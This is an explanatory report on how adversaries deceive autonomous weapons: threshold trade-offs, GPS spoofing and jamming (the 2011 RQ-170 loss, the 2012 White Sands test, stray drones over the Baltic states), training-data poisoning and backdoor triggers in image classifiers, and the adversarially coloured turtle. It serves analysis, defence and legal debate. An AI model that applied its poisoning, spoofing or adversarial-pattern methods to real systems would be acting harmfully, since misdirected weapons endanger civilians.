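# How an opponent can mislead autonomous weapons: captured machines, deceived sensors, decoys and protected sites used as cover

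## How automated fire control selects a target, and where it can be misled

Automated fire control is software that turns sensor data into a decision to fire, or a recommendation for a human operator to approve. Navies have relied on it since at least 1980, when the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, entered US service. The Phalanx searches, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement, and more than twenty other states have adopted it, as Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

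An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense uses this definition, and the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use close variants. Lundgren and Wood (2026) object in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it is very broad, because it covers landmines and missile interceptors as well as drones that run image-recognition software.

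Until recently, such weapons fired mostly at missiles and aircraft, in places with few civilians. A missile closing on a ship flies within a fairly narrow range of speeds, heights and headings. Machine learning, in which developers train software on examples instead of writing rules for it, is now extending automated targeting to vehicles and people on land. Targeting is harder there because a military truck and a civilian one can look nearly alike. Land targeting also gives the opponent, the side that tries to mislead or seize the weapon, more opportunities to work against the deployer, the side that fields it.

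### One engagement in order

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target with its warhead. Its deployer might send it behind the front line to find military supply trucks.

Much of the selection happens before launch. The operator loads a target profile (a description of the category to attack), an area and a time limit, rather than choosing an individual target. The profile comes from a longer targeting process, which NATO doctrine, in Sari's account, treats as a series of filters. The alliance's political council decides which sets of targets planners may consider, intelligence staff develop candidates, and a review checks whether each candidate is a lawful military objective. A no-strike list excludes some places altogether. The last filter is positive identification, a check just before firing that the object is the approved target. Sari expects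 autonomous weapons to take over only these late steps, with far less processing capacity than a headquarters has.

In flight, the munition has to work out where it is, often from satellite signals. Meanwhile, a camera records shape and an infrared sensor records heat. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) also lists sensors that measure speed, identify the type of propulsion, pick up sound and intercept radio emissions. Detection software marks the parts of each image that contain an object. A program called a classifier then assigns each object to a category, such as "truck" or "civilian", and attaches a confidence score, commonly a number between 0 and 1.

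Developers trained the classifier on labelled pictures, and it learned whatever patterns separated trucks from everything else. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, points out that these patterns may be irrelevant, misleading or imperceptible to a person, so a model might work in a heavy snowstorm but fail because of a bumper sticker. Models also make errors on objects unlike anything in their training data, which engineers call out of distribution. Such objects are likely to be common in war, because labelled pictures of military equipment are scarce.

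The software next compares the score with a confidence threshold, the minimum score a classification needs before the system acts on it. If the score is too low, the munition flies on. Otherwise, the system runs other checks, including whether the object is inside the permitted area and outside every prohibited zone, such as a circle around a hospital.

Another check concerns expected civilian harm. Armed forces already have a set procedure for estimating this from the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics of the attack, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that programmers could give an autonomous weapon a similar calculation and a limit. A commander might decide in advance that destroying a tank justifies at most one expected civilian death, and the weapon would hold fire if its estimate was higher. The limit could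 be raised for a concentration of tanks, which poses a greater threat than one tank.

If the object passes every check, the munition dives at it. If not, the munition holds fire and either resumes the search or requests guidance from an operator. Schmitt and Thurnher were describing what engineers might build, though. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require such checks, and landmines have none.

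### Moving the threshold

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass under the munition, of which 100 are military trucks and 900 are civilian. Some civilian vehicles resemble military ones, so the scores of the two groups overlap. With made-up but plausible scores, three settings of the threshold give these results:

| Confidence threshold | Attacks on military trucks | Missed trucks (false negatives) | Attacks on civilian vehicles (false positives) | Civilian share of all attacks |
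|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 49% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 18 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 2 | 3% |

A false positive is an attack on something that is not a target, and a false negative is a real target that the system misses or mistakes for something else. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 spares 88 civilian vehicles but lets 35 more trucks escape. As long as the scores of targets and non-targets overlap, no threshold can remove both errors. Only a better classifier or better sensors can do that.

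The surroundings matter as much as the munition's setting. If the same munition, still set at 0.9, is used on a road with 9,000 civilian vehicles and the same 100 trucks, it attacks 20 civilian vehicles along with 60 trucks. The civilian share of the vehicles it attacks rises from 3% to 25%, although the software has not changed.

A confidence score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. *SAFARI* (2026) describes a robotic system for finding hazards whose detector gave scores below 0.6 even to clearly visible, well-lit objects, so the developers set the threshold at 0.12. In three test missions, the system found 14 of the 17 objects set out for it, and in one of them it mistook rubble from a collapsed building for a human. The developers suppressed many stray errors by combining the scores from repeated sightings of the same object. This works against random errors, which come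 and go between frames, but it works less well against a decoy, a physical object or signal made to be taken for a military target, because a good decoy can produce the same error at every sighting.

The law sets no numerical threshold for doubt about a target. Schmitt and Thurnher propose that an autonomous weapon should hold fire whenever a reasonable human attacker with the same information would. The weapon should compute a lower likelihood that a target is lawful if the target is small enough to be a child, and a higher likelihood if a weapon is visible. They would also let commanders tolerate more doubt in an area of heavy fighting than in a quiet one, and adjust the threshold before launch or by remote command.

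### The opponent's two aims

An opponent who misleads an autonomous weapon usually wants it either to fire at the wrong target or to hold fire.

Kwik classifies mistaken targets by what the opponent gains when the weapon hits them. If the weapon fires on the deployer's own troops, the opponent gains a direct military advantage. Civilian deaths can reduce public support for the deployer and may force it to retire a fleet that otherwise works well. Often the opponent only wants to divert the shot and does not care what it hits instead. Kwik compares this to the false intelligence that Britain fed to Germany in the Second World War, which led German forces to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Britain was presumably trying to protect military targets.

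An opponent can make the weapon hold fire by pushing a real target's score below the threshold or getting the classifier to label a soldier "civilian". It can also mislead the checks made after the target is recognised. For example, if the software registers dozens of civilians who are not there, it may cancel the strike because the estimated harm is excessive.

These aims differ in difficulty. An opponent who only wants trucks to escape can succeed whether the classifier labels them "bus" or "haystack", but one who needs the label "civilian" has to produce that particular error, which is harder. According to Kwik, the easiest aim is to degrade accuracy without caring which errors result. This can be enough if the deployer loses faith in the system and switches it off.

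A deployer cannot defend against both aims by adjusting the threshold alone, as the table above shows. Suppose the opponent drapes its trucks with netting that lowers their scores from 0.92 to 0.85. At a threshold of 0.9, they all escape. The deployer can target them again by lowering the threshold to 0.7, but would then attack 18 civilian vehicles instead of 2. If the opponent disguises worthless objects as trucks, the deployer has reason to raise the threshold, but 40 of the 100 real trucks then escape even without camouflage.

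### Where each deception enters

| Point of entry | What the opponent does | Effect on the engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the machine | Takes over the command link or the onboard software | The opponent chooses the target or lands the weapon |
| Navigation signals | Jams satellite signals, or spoofs them (sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real) | The weapon loses its way, or compares a wrong position with its permitted area |
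| Appearance | Adds paint, netting or a printed pattern to an object | The score rises above the threshold or falls below it |
| Training data | Slips altered examples into the data before the weapon exists | The classifier carries a fault from the start |
| The scene | Sets out decoys | The software finds an object that fits the profile and has no military value |
| Rules that hold fire | Puts fighters in a protected site (a place the law of war shields from attack, such as a hospital) or near civilians | The weapon may recognise the target and still not fire |

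A stricter threshold helps against only some of these attacks. It doesn't help when the weapon has a false position, because the classifier may correctly identify a truck while the weapon is in the wrong valley. Jamming and spoofing also need not target a particular weapon. Lundgren and Wood describe many such attacks as area attacks, which deny navigation or communication to whatever is in the area.

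The last row poses a different problem because the rules that stop a weapon from firing exist to protect civilians. The more reliably the weapon follows them, the more an opponent gains by exploiting them. Better image recognition does not solve this. A deployer can loosen the rules, which puts civilians at greater risk, or keep them and accept that some targets will escape.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

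Deception through the training data is the hardest kind to notice on the battlefield because the opponent completes it before the battle. In this method, called poisoning, the opponent inserts altered examples so that the system learns an error. Kwik compares it to a squad whose instructors, using a secretly altered course, taught it to rush to the middle of any room with a red carpet. The squad performs well for years, and its commander cannot discover the fault until the squad first enters such a room.

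Good military pictures are rare, so developers may use public collections, gather images from the internet, adapt a model that someone else trained, or pay outsiders to label images. The Pentagon has used gig workers to label data for drone software. Each of these shortcuts gives outsiders a chance to corrupt the resulting model. An opponent may not need to break into anything, because it can post altered pictures online and wait for a careless developer to collect them.

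A backdoor is a more precise form of poisoning. The opponent picks a trigger, such as a small mark, and adds training examples in which that mark always goes with a chosen wrong answer. The trained classifier works normally when the mark is absent. In one experiment that Kwik cites, researchers trained a digit-reading program this way, and it returned "8" for any digit once they added a single pixel in the bottom right corner of the picture. Ordinary tests would miss such a fault unless they happened to include the trigger. A whole fleet may share one base model, and one trigger would then work on every weapon in it.

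How serious a threat backdoors pose to weapons remains uncertain. Kwik's examples are a spam filter and the digit reader, and he says a sophisticated opponent could theoretically backdoor a weapon. The opponent would also have to reach the data early, guess which data the developer will use, and hope that later training does not remove the trigger. An adversarial input, a pattern or object designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer, needs no such access, because the opponent only has to place it where the sensor will record it. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons already listed enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of industry among the possible causes of unintended engagements.

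### Who can stop the weapon

The Pentagon distinguishes three degrees of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without an operator choosing them or supervising it.

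Real systems don't always fit neatly into these categories. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones carried software that could correct their course, identify and prioritise targets and detonate after losing the radio link. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives another example, the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril, which can carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them as operator-supervised, but its chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each engagement. The American Patriot and Israel's Iron Dome air defence systems are clearer cases of supervision, because both can engage incoming missiles or rockets automatically while an operator stands ready to intervene.

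Israel's Harpy, which has hunted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, is the old example of a weapon that acts alone. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, is a newer, disputed one. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can select and engage targets with no operator involved. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, first says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia has come closest. It later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The V2U's degree of independence is best treated as unsettled.

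Most drones depend on a continuous radio link and become useless when an opponent jams it. Deployers respond by moving more of the work onto the drone itself, and automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, according to CSIS. Successful jamming therefore encourages the use of software that the opponent can try to deceive.

Human approval catches some of these deceptions. A person may reject a plywood truck that the software scored at 0.93. But an operator working from a screen often sees only the processed picture, with boxes and labels already added. Kwik notes that an opponent could distort that picture until the operator approves a strike on a compound belonging to the operator's own side. Decision-support software, which recommends targets and leaves the firing to people, has the same weakness. Sari observes that such software may reduce the operator's role to confirming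 its recommendations.

US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but has never defined the phrase precisely. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out guidelines for reducing the probability and consequences of failures. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days. A Senate panel has approved more specific requirements, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, including a means for operators to intervene or terminate an engagement, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Such records would at least help investigators determine how an opponent had misled the weapon.

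### The legal rules of attack

Three rules of the law of war govern any attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. If a person's status is in doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is a civilian.

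Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test is what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not the harm that actually results.

The rules on precautions in attack require an attacker to take constant care to spare civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive.

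The opponent may lawfully use ruses, such as camouflage or decoys, but not perfidy, because it abuses the enemy's respect for legal protection.

Lawyers disagree about when a deployer must finish verifying a target that software will pick. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that the operator must do so before launch. Sari argues that the duty applies to a specific target, such as a particular truck, rather than to trucks as a category, so it continues after activation, until the weapon has identified a specific target. Deception makes this argument important in practice, because an opponent can move a decoy into place or drive a real launcher into a hospital yard after the weapon is activated. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly conclude that the longer a weapon runs on its last human instructions, the greater the risk of results its commander did not foresee,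 and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

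## The drone Iran captured in 2011: taking over a machine or its navigation

In early December 2011, Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a US stealth surveillance drone, and put it on display nearly intact. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes it as a CIA aircraft with minor damage to its undercarriage, probably from a rough landing. *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (The Aviationist, 2011) places the loss over Kashmar, a city in north-eastern Iran about 225 kilometres from the Afghan border. How the drone came down remains uncertain. This matters for any weapon that finds its own way to a target, because Iran claimed to have captured the drone without breaking into its controls.

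### The Iranian account and the doubts about it

The account came from an Iranian engineer who spoke anonymously to The Christian Science Monitor. The engineer said that Iranian specialists jammed the radio link between the drone and its operators, and that the drone switched to autopilot and headed for its base in Afghanistan by satellite navigation. The team then transmitted false GPS signals, and the drone landed "on its own where we wanted it to", as quoted in AVweb's *Iran*. The team had picked a landing place in line with the Afghan base and at the same altitude, which made the deception simpler.

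A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and American officials insisted that neither weaponry nor technology had brought the drone down. Outside specialists explained their doubts in more detail in The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft flying at perhaps 12 kilometres, jam an encrypted signal at that height for a long time, and supply a false signal that the navigation system accepted. Dennis Gormley, an expert on unmanned aircraft at the University of Pittsburgh, thought it implausible that Iran's radars could even find the drone. An aviation website replied that a Russian system Iran had recently acquired could have picked up the drone's own radio traffic. Harry Raduege, a retired US Air Force general, accepted that GPS signals were weak but dismissed the idea of defeating their encryption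 as science fiction.

Iran may not have needed to break the encryption on the drone's military navigation signals. Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims highly questionable, but they report a conjecture that the drone was programmed to switch to unencrypted civilian signals whenever an opponent jammed the military ones. If so, Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civilian ones.

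Most of the specialists thought it more likely that the drone had failed, for mechanical or other reasons, and glided to a rough landing. Iran replied that such a landing would have done more damage, but several specialists noticed that Iran had hidden the landing gear, where the damage would show. Mechanical failure requires fewer unlikely events, and Iran had an obvious motive to claim a technical triumph, although the engineer did not know at first that the newspaper would publish the interview. The case proves that an opponent can obtain a nearly intact drone, but not that Iran obtained this one by sending false signals.

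### How false signals shift a position estimate

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time satellite signals take to reach it. Each signal includes the time it was sent, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. With signals from four or more satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. Changing a signal's apparent travel time by one millionth of a second changes the calculated distance by about 300 metres.

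Spoofing replaces the real navigation signals with imitations whose timing fits a different place, so a receiver that is working correctly calculates the wrong position. Civilian GPS is vulnerable to this because its signals are unencrypted and carry no proof of origin, as Wesson and Humphreys point out in *Hacking Drones* (2013).

The autopilot then corrects an error that does not exist. If a drone has orders to hover over one spot and false signals put its estimated position 50 metres north of that spot, the autopilot flies the drone 50 metres south. Likewise, an attack drone flying to fixed coordinates will dive 3 kilometres west of the target if its estimated position is 3 kilometres too far east.

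Jamming is a cruder method that drowns out the satellite signals, so the drone has to estimate its position by other means. The opponent has little control over where it goes.

### The Texas demonstration of 2012

The loss of the RQ-170 raised the question of whether an opponent could take over a drone, which engineers could test on a civilian aircraft. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a team from the University of Texas at Austin tried to capture a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's own unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter about 1.5 metres long that weighed about 4.5 kilograms and resembled the drones that police forces used.

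The drone hovered automatically about 18 metres above the ground, and the team's transmitter was on a hilltop about 620 metres away. The drone's receiver accepted the imitation signals as soon as the transmitter began sending them. The false data indicated that the drone was drifting, so the autopilot steered the opposite way. A safety pilot stood by to keep the aircraft from going out of control.

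In the last three trials, the team forced the drone sharply downwards. The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but its navigation software still used the vertical speed from GPS, so a false climb made the autopilot descend. A second sensor therefore gives less protection if false data can still enter the calculation by another route.

Shepard and colleagues concluded that they had achieved short-term control in three dimensions. They acknowledged that this was far from flying the drone wherever they liked, which is much harder than making it crash. Once the false signals take over, the autopilot can no longer correct the drone's real movements, so the person sending the signals has to. That person must know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment, and must predict how the autopilot will react and where it is trying to go.

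The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* called the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that such a capture was feasible. The test did not confirm Iran's claim, because the Hornet Mini relied on open civilian signals, hovered in view and flew within a kilometre of the transmitter. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014) later covered both the theory and the practice. In its title, "capture" means taking over the drone's estimate of its position and "control" means directing where the drone actually goes, two achievements that the word "hijack" does not distinguish.

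In 2022, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* reported trials in a controlled chamber on popular drones made by DJI and Autel. The drones were still vulnerable to false GPS signals ten years after White Sands, but taking complete control of them still required careful adjustment of those signals in real time.

### Turning the weapon on its owner

An opponent who captures a weapon might fire it, spoil its attack, or take it apart to learn how it works. People most fear that the opponent will fire it. After the US lost the RQ-170, David Aitel, the president of a US cybersecurity company, told The Christian Science Monitor that an armed drone shooting at friendly troops or an embassy would be a "nightmare scenario". He said a drone landing in Iran was not as bad as it could be.

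An opponent cannot make a drone release a missile with false satellite signals alone. That requires control of the command link or the onboard software, and the Iranian engineer did not claim to have broken into either. A one-way attack drone is more vulnerable because the aircraft is itself the munition, so diverting it changes where it explodes. Steering it into a chosen building would still require the precise tracking that the Texas team found so difficult, and at a much greater distance. Making an attack fail is much easier, and there are many probable examples.

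### Drones that came down in the wrong country

Ukraine attacks Russian oil terminals and other sites near the Baltic Sea with long-range drones, and Russia defends these sites partly by jamming and spoofing. In 2025, a Ukrainian attack drone exploded in Estonia about 80 kilometres from the Russian border. According to TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War*, Estonian officials blamed Russian jamming and thought the drone had probably been heading for a gas plant near St Petersburg.

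Such cases became more frequent in 2026. A drone crashed in Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later, one crashed in Latvia and another hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, without interrupting the electricity supply. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, gives Russian electronic warfare as the likely cause of all three crashes. Finnish border guards found another drone on a frozen lake on 1 April, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026).

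The most politically damaging incident came on 7 May, when two drones flew into Latvia from Russia and hit a fuel depot at Rēzekne. The tanks were empty and nobody was hurt, but the Latvian defence minister resigned within days, as C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top level resignation* (2026) reports. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian. He also said investigations had proved that Russia deliberately diverted them, according to Ukrinform's *Drone incidents in Latvia caused by Russian EW, Ukraine's FM Sybiha says*. On the day of the crash, Russia had instead accused Ukraine of using Latvian airspace to attack St Petersburg, as The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026) reports.

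Sybiha was speaking for a government whose drones had just hit a friendly country. He claimed only that Russia pushed the drones away from targets in Russia, not that it aimed them at Latvian oil tanks. Jamming or spoofing over a wide area could produce the same result without anyone choosing where the drones would fall.

The strikes at Rēzekne may have had a further cause. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for unmanned systems, noted that both drones hit the same point. According to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he thought their programming might include some artificial intelligence. If so, the drones may have gone off course, and image-recognition software may then have found something that resembled the oil facility they had been sent to destroy. This is conjecture, but it shows how two safeguards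 could fail together. A camera that corrects small navigation errors in the last seconds of flight might, after a large error, guide the drone precisely onto oil tanks in the wrong country.

The diversions continued into November. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down a probable Ukrainian drone over Estonia. The Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026) describes heavy Russian electronic warfare at the time, including GPS spoofing. In August, a Ukrainian drone was shot down after entering Latvia from Belarus, "most likely" also under the influence of Russian electronic warfare, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026). On the night before 11 November, at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace and people in all three Baltic countries received warnings to take shelter, as Sytas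 and Golubkova report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (2026).

By early December, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones in its airspace on 12 days, and six of the drones had fallen on its territory. Defence Minister Martin Herem was more careful about causes than Sybiha. In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Herem lists human or technical errors in setting the route, electronic interference and damage from Russian air defences, and says that one November flight has no confirmed explanation. Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in that period, so at most 2% of them ended up there. That figure is a poor measure of how often Russian interference works, because the Estonian count leaves out drones that miss their targets and fall in Russia or the sea.

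### What a captured machine reveals

An opponent that recovers a diverted drone can use what it learns against every later drone of the same type. Iran claimed that its engineers had worked out their method from less advanced drones it had captured or shot down earlier, according to TechCentral.ie's *US spy drone 'tricked' into Iran landing by GPS spoofing* (2011). The reasoning is sound even if the story of the RQ-170 is false, because drones of different models may share navigation equipment and programmed behaviour, such as what they do when the radio link fails.

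The most valuable part of a captured autonomous weapon may be its targeting software. Kwik notes that an opponent trying to fool a classifier from a distance often cannot know what label the system has given an object, because the opponent has no access to the system. If a weapon flies past a disguised truck, the disguise may have worked, or the weapon may have run short of fuel, or the truck may have been outside the permitted area.

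An opponent that captured a working weapon could remove much of this uncertainty. It could study which objects score above the confidence threshold and test a disguise before painting a whole fleet. If the mission data survived, the opponent might also learn the target profile, the prohibited zones and the amount of expected civilian harm that makes the weapon hold fire. It could then put its launchers where the weapon will not shoot.

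How much an opponent learns from a captured weapon depends on its condition, whether the deployer encrypted its memory, and how soon the deployer changes the software. Little remains to study after a weapon explodes on its target, but an opponent may recover one intact if it loses its way and lands softly.

### Defences and the weaknesses they bring

Signed signals are the most direct answer to spoofing. The satellite adds a digital signature that a receiver can check and an impostor cannot produce in advance. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues found that the proposals for signing civilian GPS signals were at least several years from use and would leave five minutes between checks of any one signal. Galileo, the European satellite system, has since begun to sign its civilian navigation messages. Military receivers already use encrypted signals. But neither measure prevents jamming, and a drone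 that rejects a false position still needs a true one. If its designers let it fall back on unprotected signals, an opponent only has to jam the protected ones before spoofing the others, as Iran is supposed to have done.

Receivers can also look for signs of forgery, such as an unusual amount of radio power or signals that all arrive from one direction. Shepard and colleagues considered none of these checks foolproof. Reflections from buildings and hills can resemble an attack, and some of the better methods need extra antennas, which add cost. Even when a receiver detects an attack, the drone still needs a way to respond, and Wesson and Humphreys saw no good fallback for a drone that had lost both GPS and its control link.

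Inertial navigation needs no outside signal, so no one can jam it by radio. Sensors measure every acceleration and turn, and a computer adds them up to estimate how far the drone has moved from its starting point. But small errors accumulate. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. With an error of 0.001 metres per second squared, the estimate is off by 1.8 metres after one minute and by 180 metres after ten. Better sensors slow this growth but cost more, which matters for a drone that flies only once. Long flights therefore need occasional corrections from another source.

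A camera can help a drone find its position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, and can also recognise the target at the end of the flight. An opponent cannot fake a landscape with a radio transmitter, but darkness, fog, snow and bomb damage can all make the view differ from the picture. Using a camera therefore avoids a weakness in radio reception but introduces the risk of recognition errors. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (July 2026), from the Radionavigation Laboratory group that had carried out the White Sands test, called machine vision brittle, and an opponent can exploit that with paint alone.

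Erasing a lost weapon's software and mission data would limit what a captor learns, but it is hard to determine when a weapon has been lost. An erase command from the operator may not arrive, since the opponent has probably jammed the link. An automatic trigger on the weapon may rely on the same position estimate that the opponent has falsified. In the Iranian engineer's version of events, the RQ-170's navigation system registered a normal landing at its home base, which would not have triggered an automatic erasure. A more sensitive trigger would detect more captures, but it would also let an opponent disable working weapons by imitating the conditions of a loss. Erasure also destroys the records that would show the deployer how the deception worked, unless the weapon has already transmitted them.

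These defences work best in combination, because an opponent then has to produce several false readings that agree. But the deployer has to decide in advance what the weapon will do when its readings conflict. An opponent can easily defeat a drone that turns back at every discrepancy, but if the drone continues regardless, it may hit the wrong target, such as an oil depot in Latvia. For weapons that fly near a border or a city, it is usually better to stop the attack, provided the weapon can come down somewhere harmless.

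### Who answers for a seized or diverted weapon

The Oslo Manual is a restatement of the law of armed conflict that a group of experts published in 2020. Under its Rule 45, a person who seizes control of a weapon system becomes responsible for its later use, to a degree that depends on how much control the person has and how long it lasts. If the person acts for a state, the state is also responsible. A hacker who fully controls an enemy drone therefore has an attacker's duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The manual is not a treaty, but courts and governments may draw on it.

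Partial control is harder. The commentary on Rule 45 distinguishes three situations, which Kwik reads as follows:

| What the interfering side does | Who has the attacker's duties |
|---|---|
| Knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target, or a category of targets, of its own choice | The interfering side |
| Interferes with the intention of making the weapon hit civilians or protected objects, or strike indiscriminately | The interfering side |
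| Interferes without that intention, but can foresee that the weapon's attacks will become indiscriminate | The deployer, though the interference probably conflicts with general duties to protect civilians |

According to the commentary, it may be impossible to hold either side responsible if the weapon crashes into civilians while both are struggling for control of it.

Two identical explosions can thus fall under different rules depending on what the interfering side intended. Kwik finds this a peculiar way to allocate an attacker's duties, although it is common in criminal law, and would give more weight to whether the harm was foreseeable. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, defends a distinction close to the manual's. He argues that when a defender merely knocks a weapon off course, which he calls a "parry", the side that fired it remains the attacker. He repeats the point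 in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), but concedes that many cases between full takeover and simple deflection will be hard to classify.

On Boothby's view, Russian jamming that sent drones off course over Latvia was a parry, unless Russia chose where they fell. No public information about the Rēzekne incident shows that it did. Rule 45 also may not cover such jamming, because its commentary is about hackers, and someone who jams a satellite signal has not entered the weapon's systems.

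CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, gives less weight to motive. In one invented case, a state hacks an incoming missile to save its own civilians and sends it back into a neighbourhood of the state that fired it. The exercise treats this as a new and unlawful attack. The defender's motive does not excuse it, because the defender knew what the missile would do. But the legal definition of an attack requires violence "against the adversary", so the exercise does not count redirecting a missile onto the defender's own territory as an attack.

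The same wording creates a problem for Rēzekne, because Latvia was not a party to the war. Boothby considers a missile deflected into a neighbouring state under a different body of law, the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force. The state that deflected the missile, the state that launched it, or both might have broken the ban. Boothby leaves this open, but says the answer may depend on whether either state knew in advance where the missile would go. Neither Russia nor Ukraine can easily call such an outcome a surprise after 39 entries into Estonia alone.

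*Scenario 27* suggests that the precautions a deployer must take before an attack may include protecting a missile's control system against intrusion, as far as is realistically possible, although it finds no explicit state practice to support this. The same argument would extend to navigation. A commander who sends drones through known jamming along a border can foresee that some will stray, and can plan for this by choosing a suitable route, a backup sensor or a rule for abandoning the attack.

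## The toy turtle classified as a rifle: making a harmless object look like a target

An adversarial input can be a harmless-looking object, whereas spoofing a drone requires a transmitter. The best-known example is a toy turtle that researchers, most of them at MIT, 3D-printed in 2017. Anyone can see that it is a turtle, but one of Google's image classifiers labelled it "rifle" in most of the photographs the researchers took.

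### How the researchers made the turtle

Researchers could already fool a classifier by slightly changing the pixels of a digital picture. But such pictures often stopped working when printed and photographed from a new angle or in different light, which suggested that real systems might be safe. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) looked for a pattern that would fool a classifier across many views. They kept the toy turtle's shape and changed only its surface colours.

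Their program began with an ordinary turtle and a wrong label, "rifle", which they had picked at random. It generated pictures of the turtle in batches of 40, with random rotations, distances, backgrounds and lighting, and with simulated camera noise and printing errors. For each picture, it calculated the probability the classifier gave to "rifle" and how a small colour change at each point on the turtle would affect that probability. It then recoloured the turtle slightly to raise the average probability and repeated the process with new views.

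In symbols, the program searched for the colouring *x*′ that gives the highest value of

E[ log *P*(*y* | *t*(*x*′)) − λ · *d*(*t*(*x*′), *t*(*x*)) ]

*x* is the original colouring and *t* is one random set of viewing conditions, so *t*(*x*′) is a picture of the recoloured turtle under those conditions. *P* is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label *y*, and E is the average over all viewing conditions. The last term keeps the recoloured object looking like a turtle. In that term, *d* is the visible colour difference between the recoloured and original versions, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts.

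The logarithm penalises a colouring that fails badly from even a few angles. Suppose one colouring gets a probability of 0.9 from nine angles and 0.01 from a tenth, while another gets 0.7 from all ten. The first has the higher average probability (0.81 against 0.70) but the lower average logarithm (−0.56 against −0.36), so the program chooses the second.

The researchers printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier had recognised an unaltered print every time, but it labelled this one a rifle in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. For a baseball coloured to pass as an espresso, the results were 59% "espresso", 31% other errors and 10% correct, again compared with 100% correct for an unaltered print. The other wrong labels were often close to the intended one, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the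 turtle. In a weapon that looks for armed people, those labels might be as dangerous as "rifle".

### Printed patterns since the turtle

The turtle experiment is now dated, as it used a classifier from 2015. The classifier only had to name a single object, and the researchers had full access to its inner workings. The simulated camera distance also varied by only a fifth, far less than a munition's distance from its target changes during an attack.

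Most recent studies test the opposite error, in which a pattern hides a real target. They are still a useful guide, because a pattern that creates a false target must also still work when it is printed and seen from different distances and in different light. It would probably succeed less often than a pattern that hides a target, since it has to produce one particular label.

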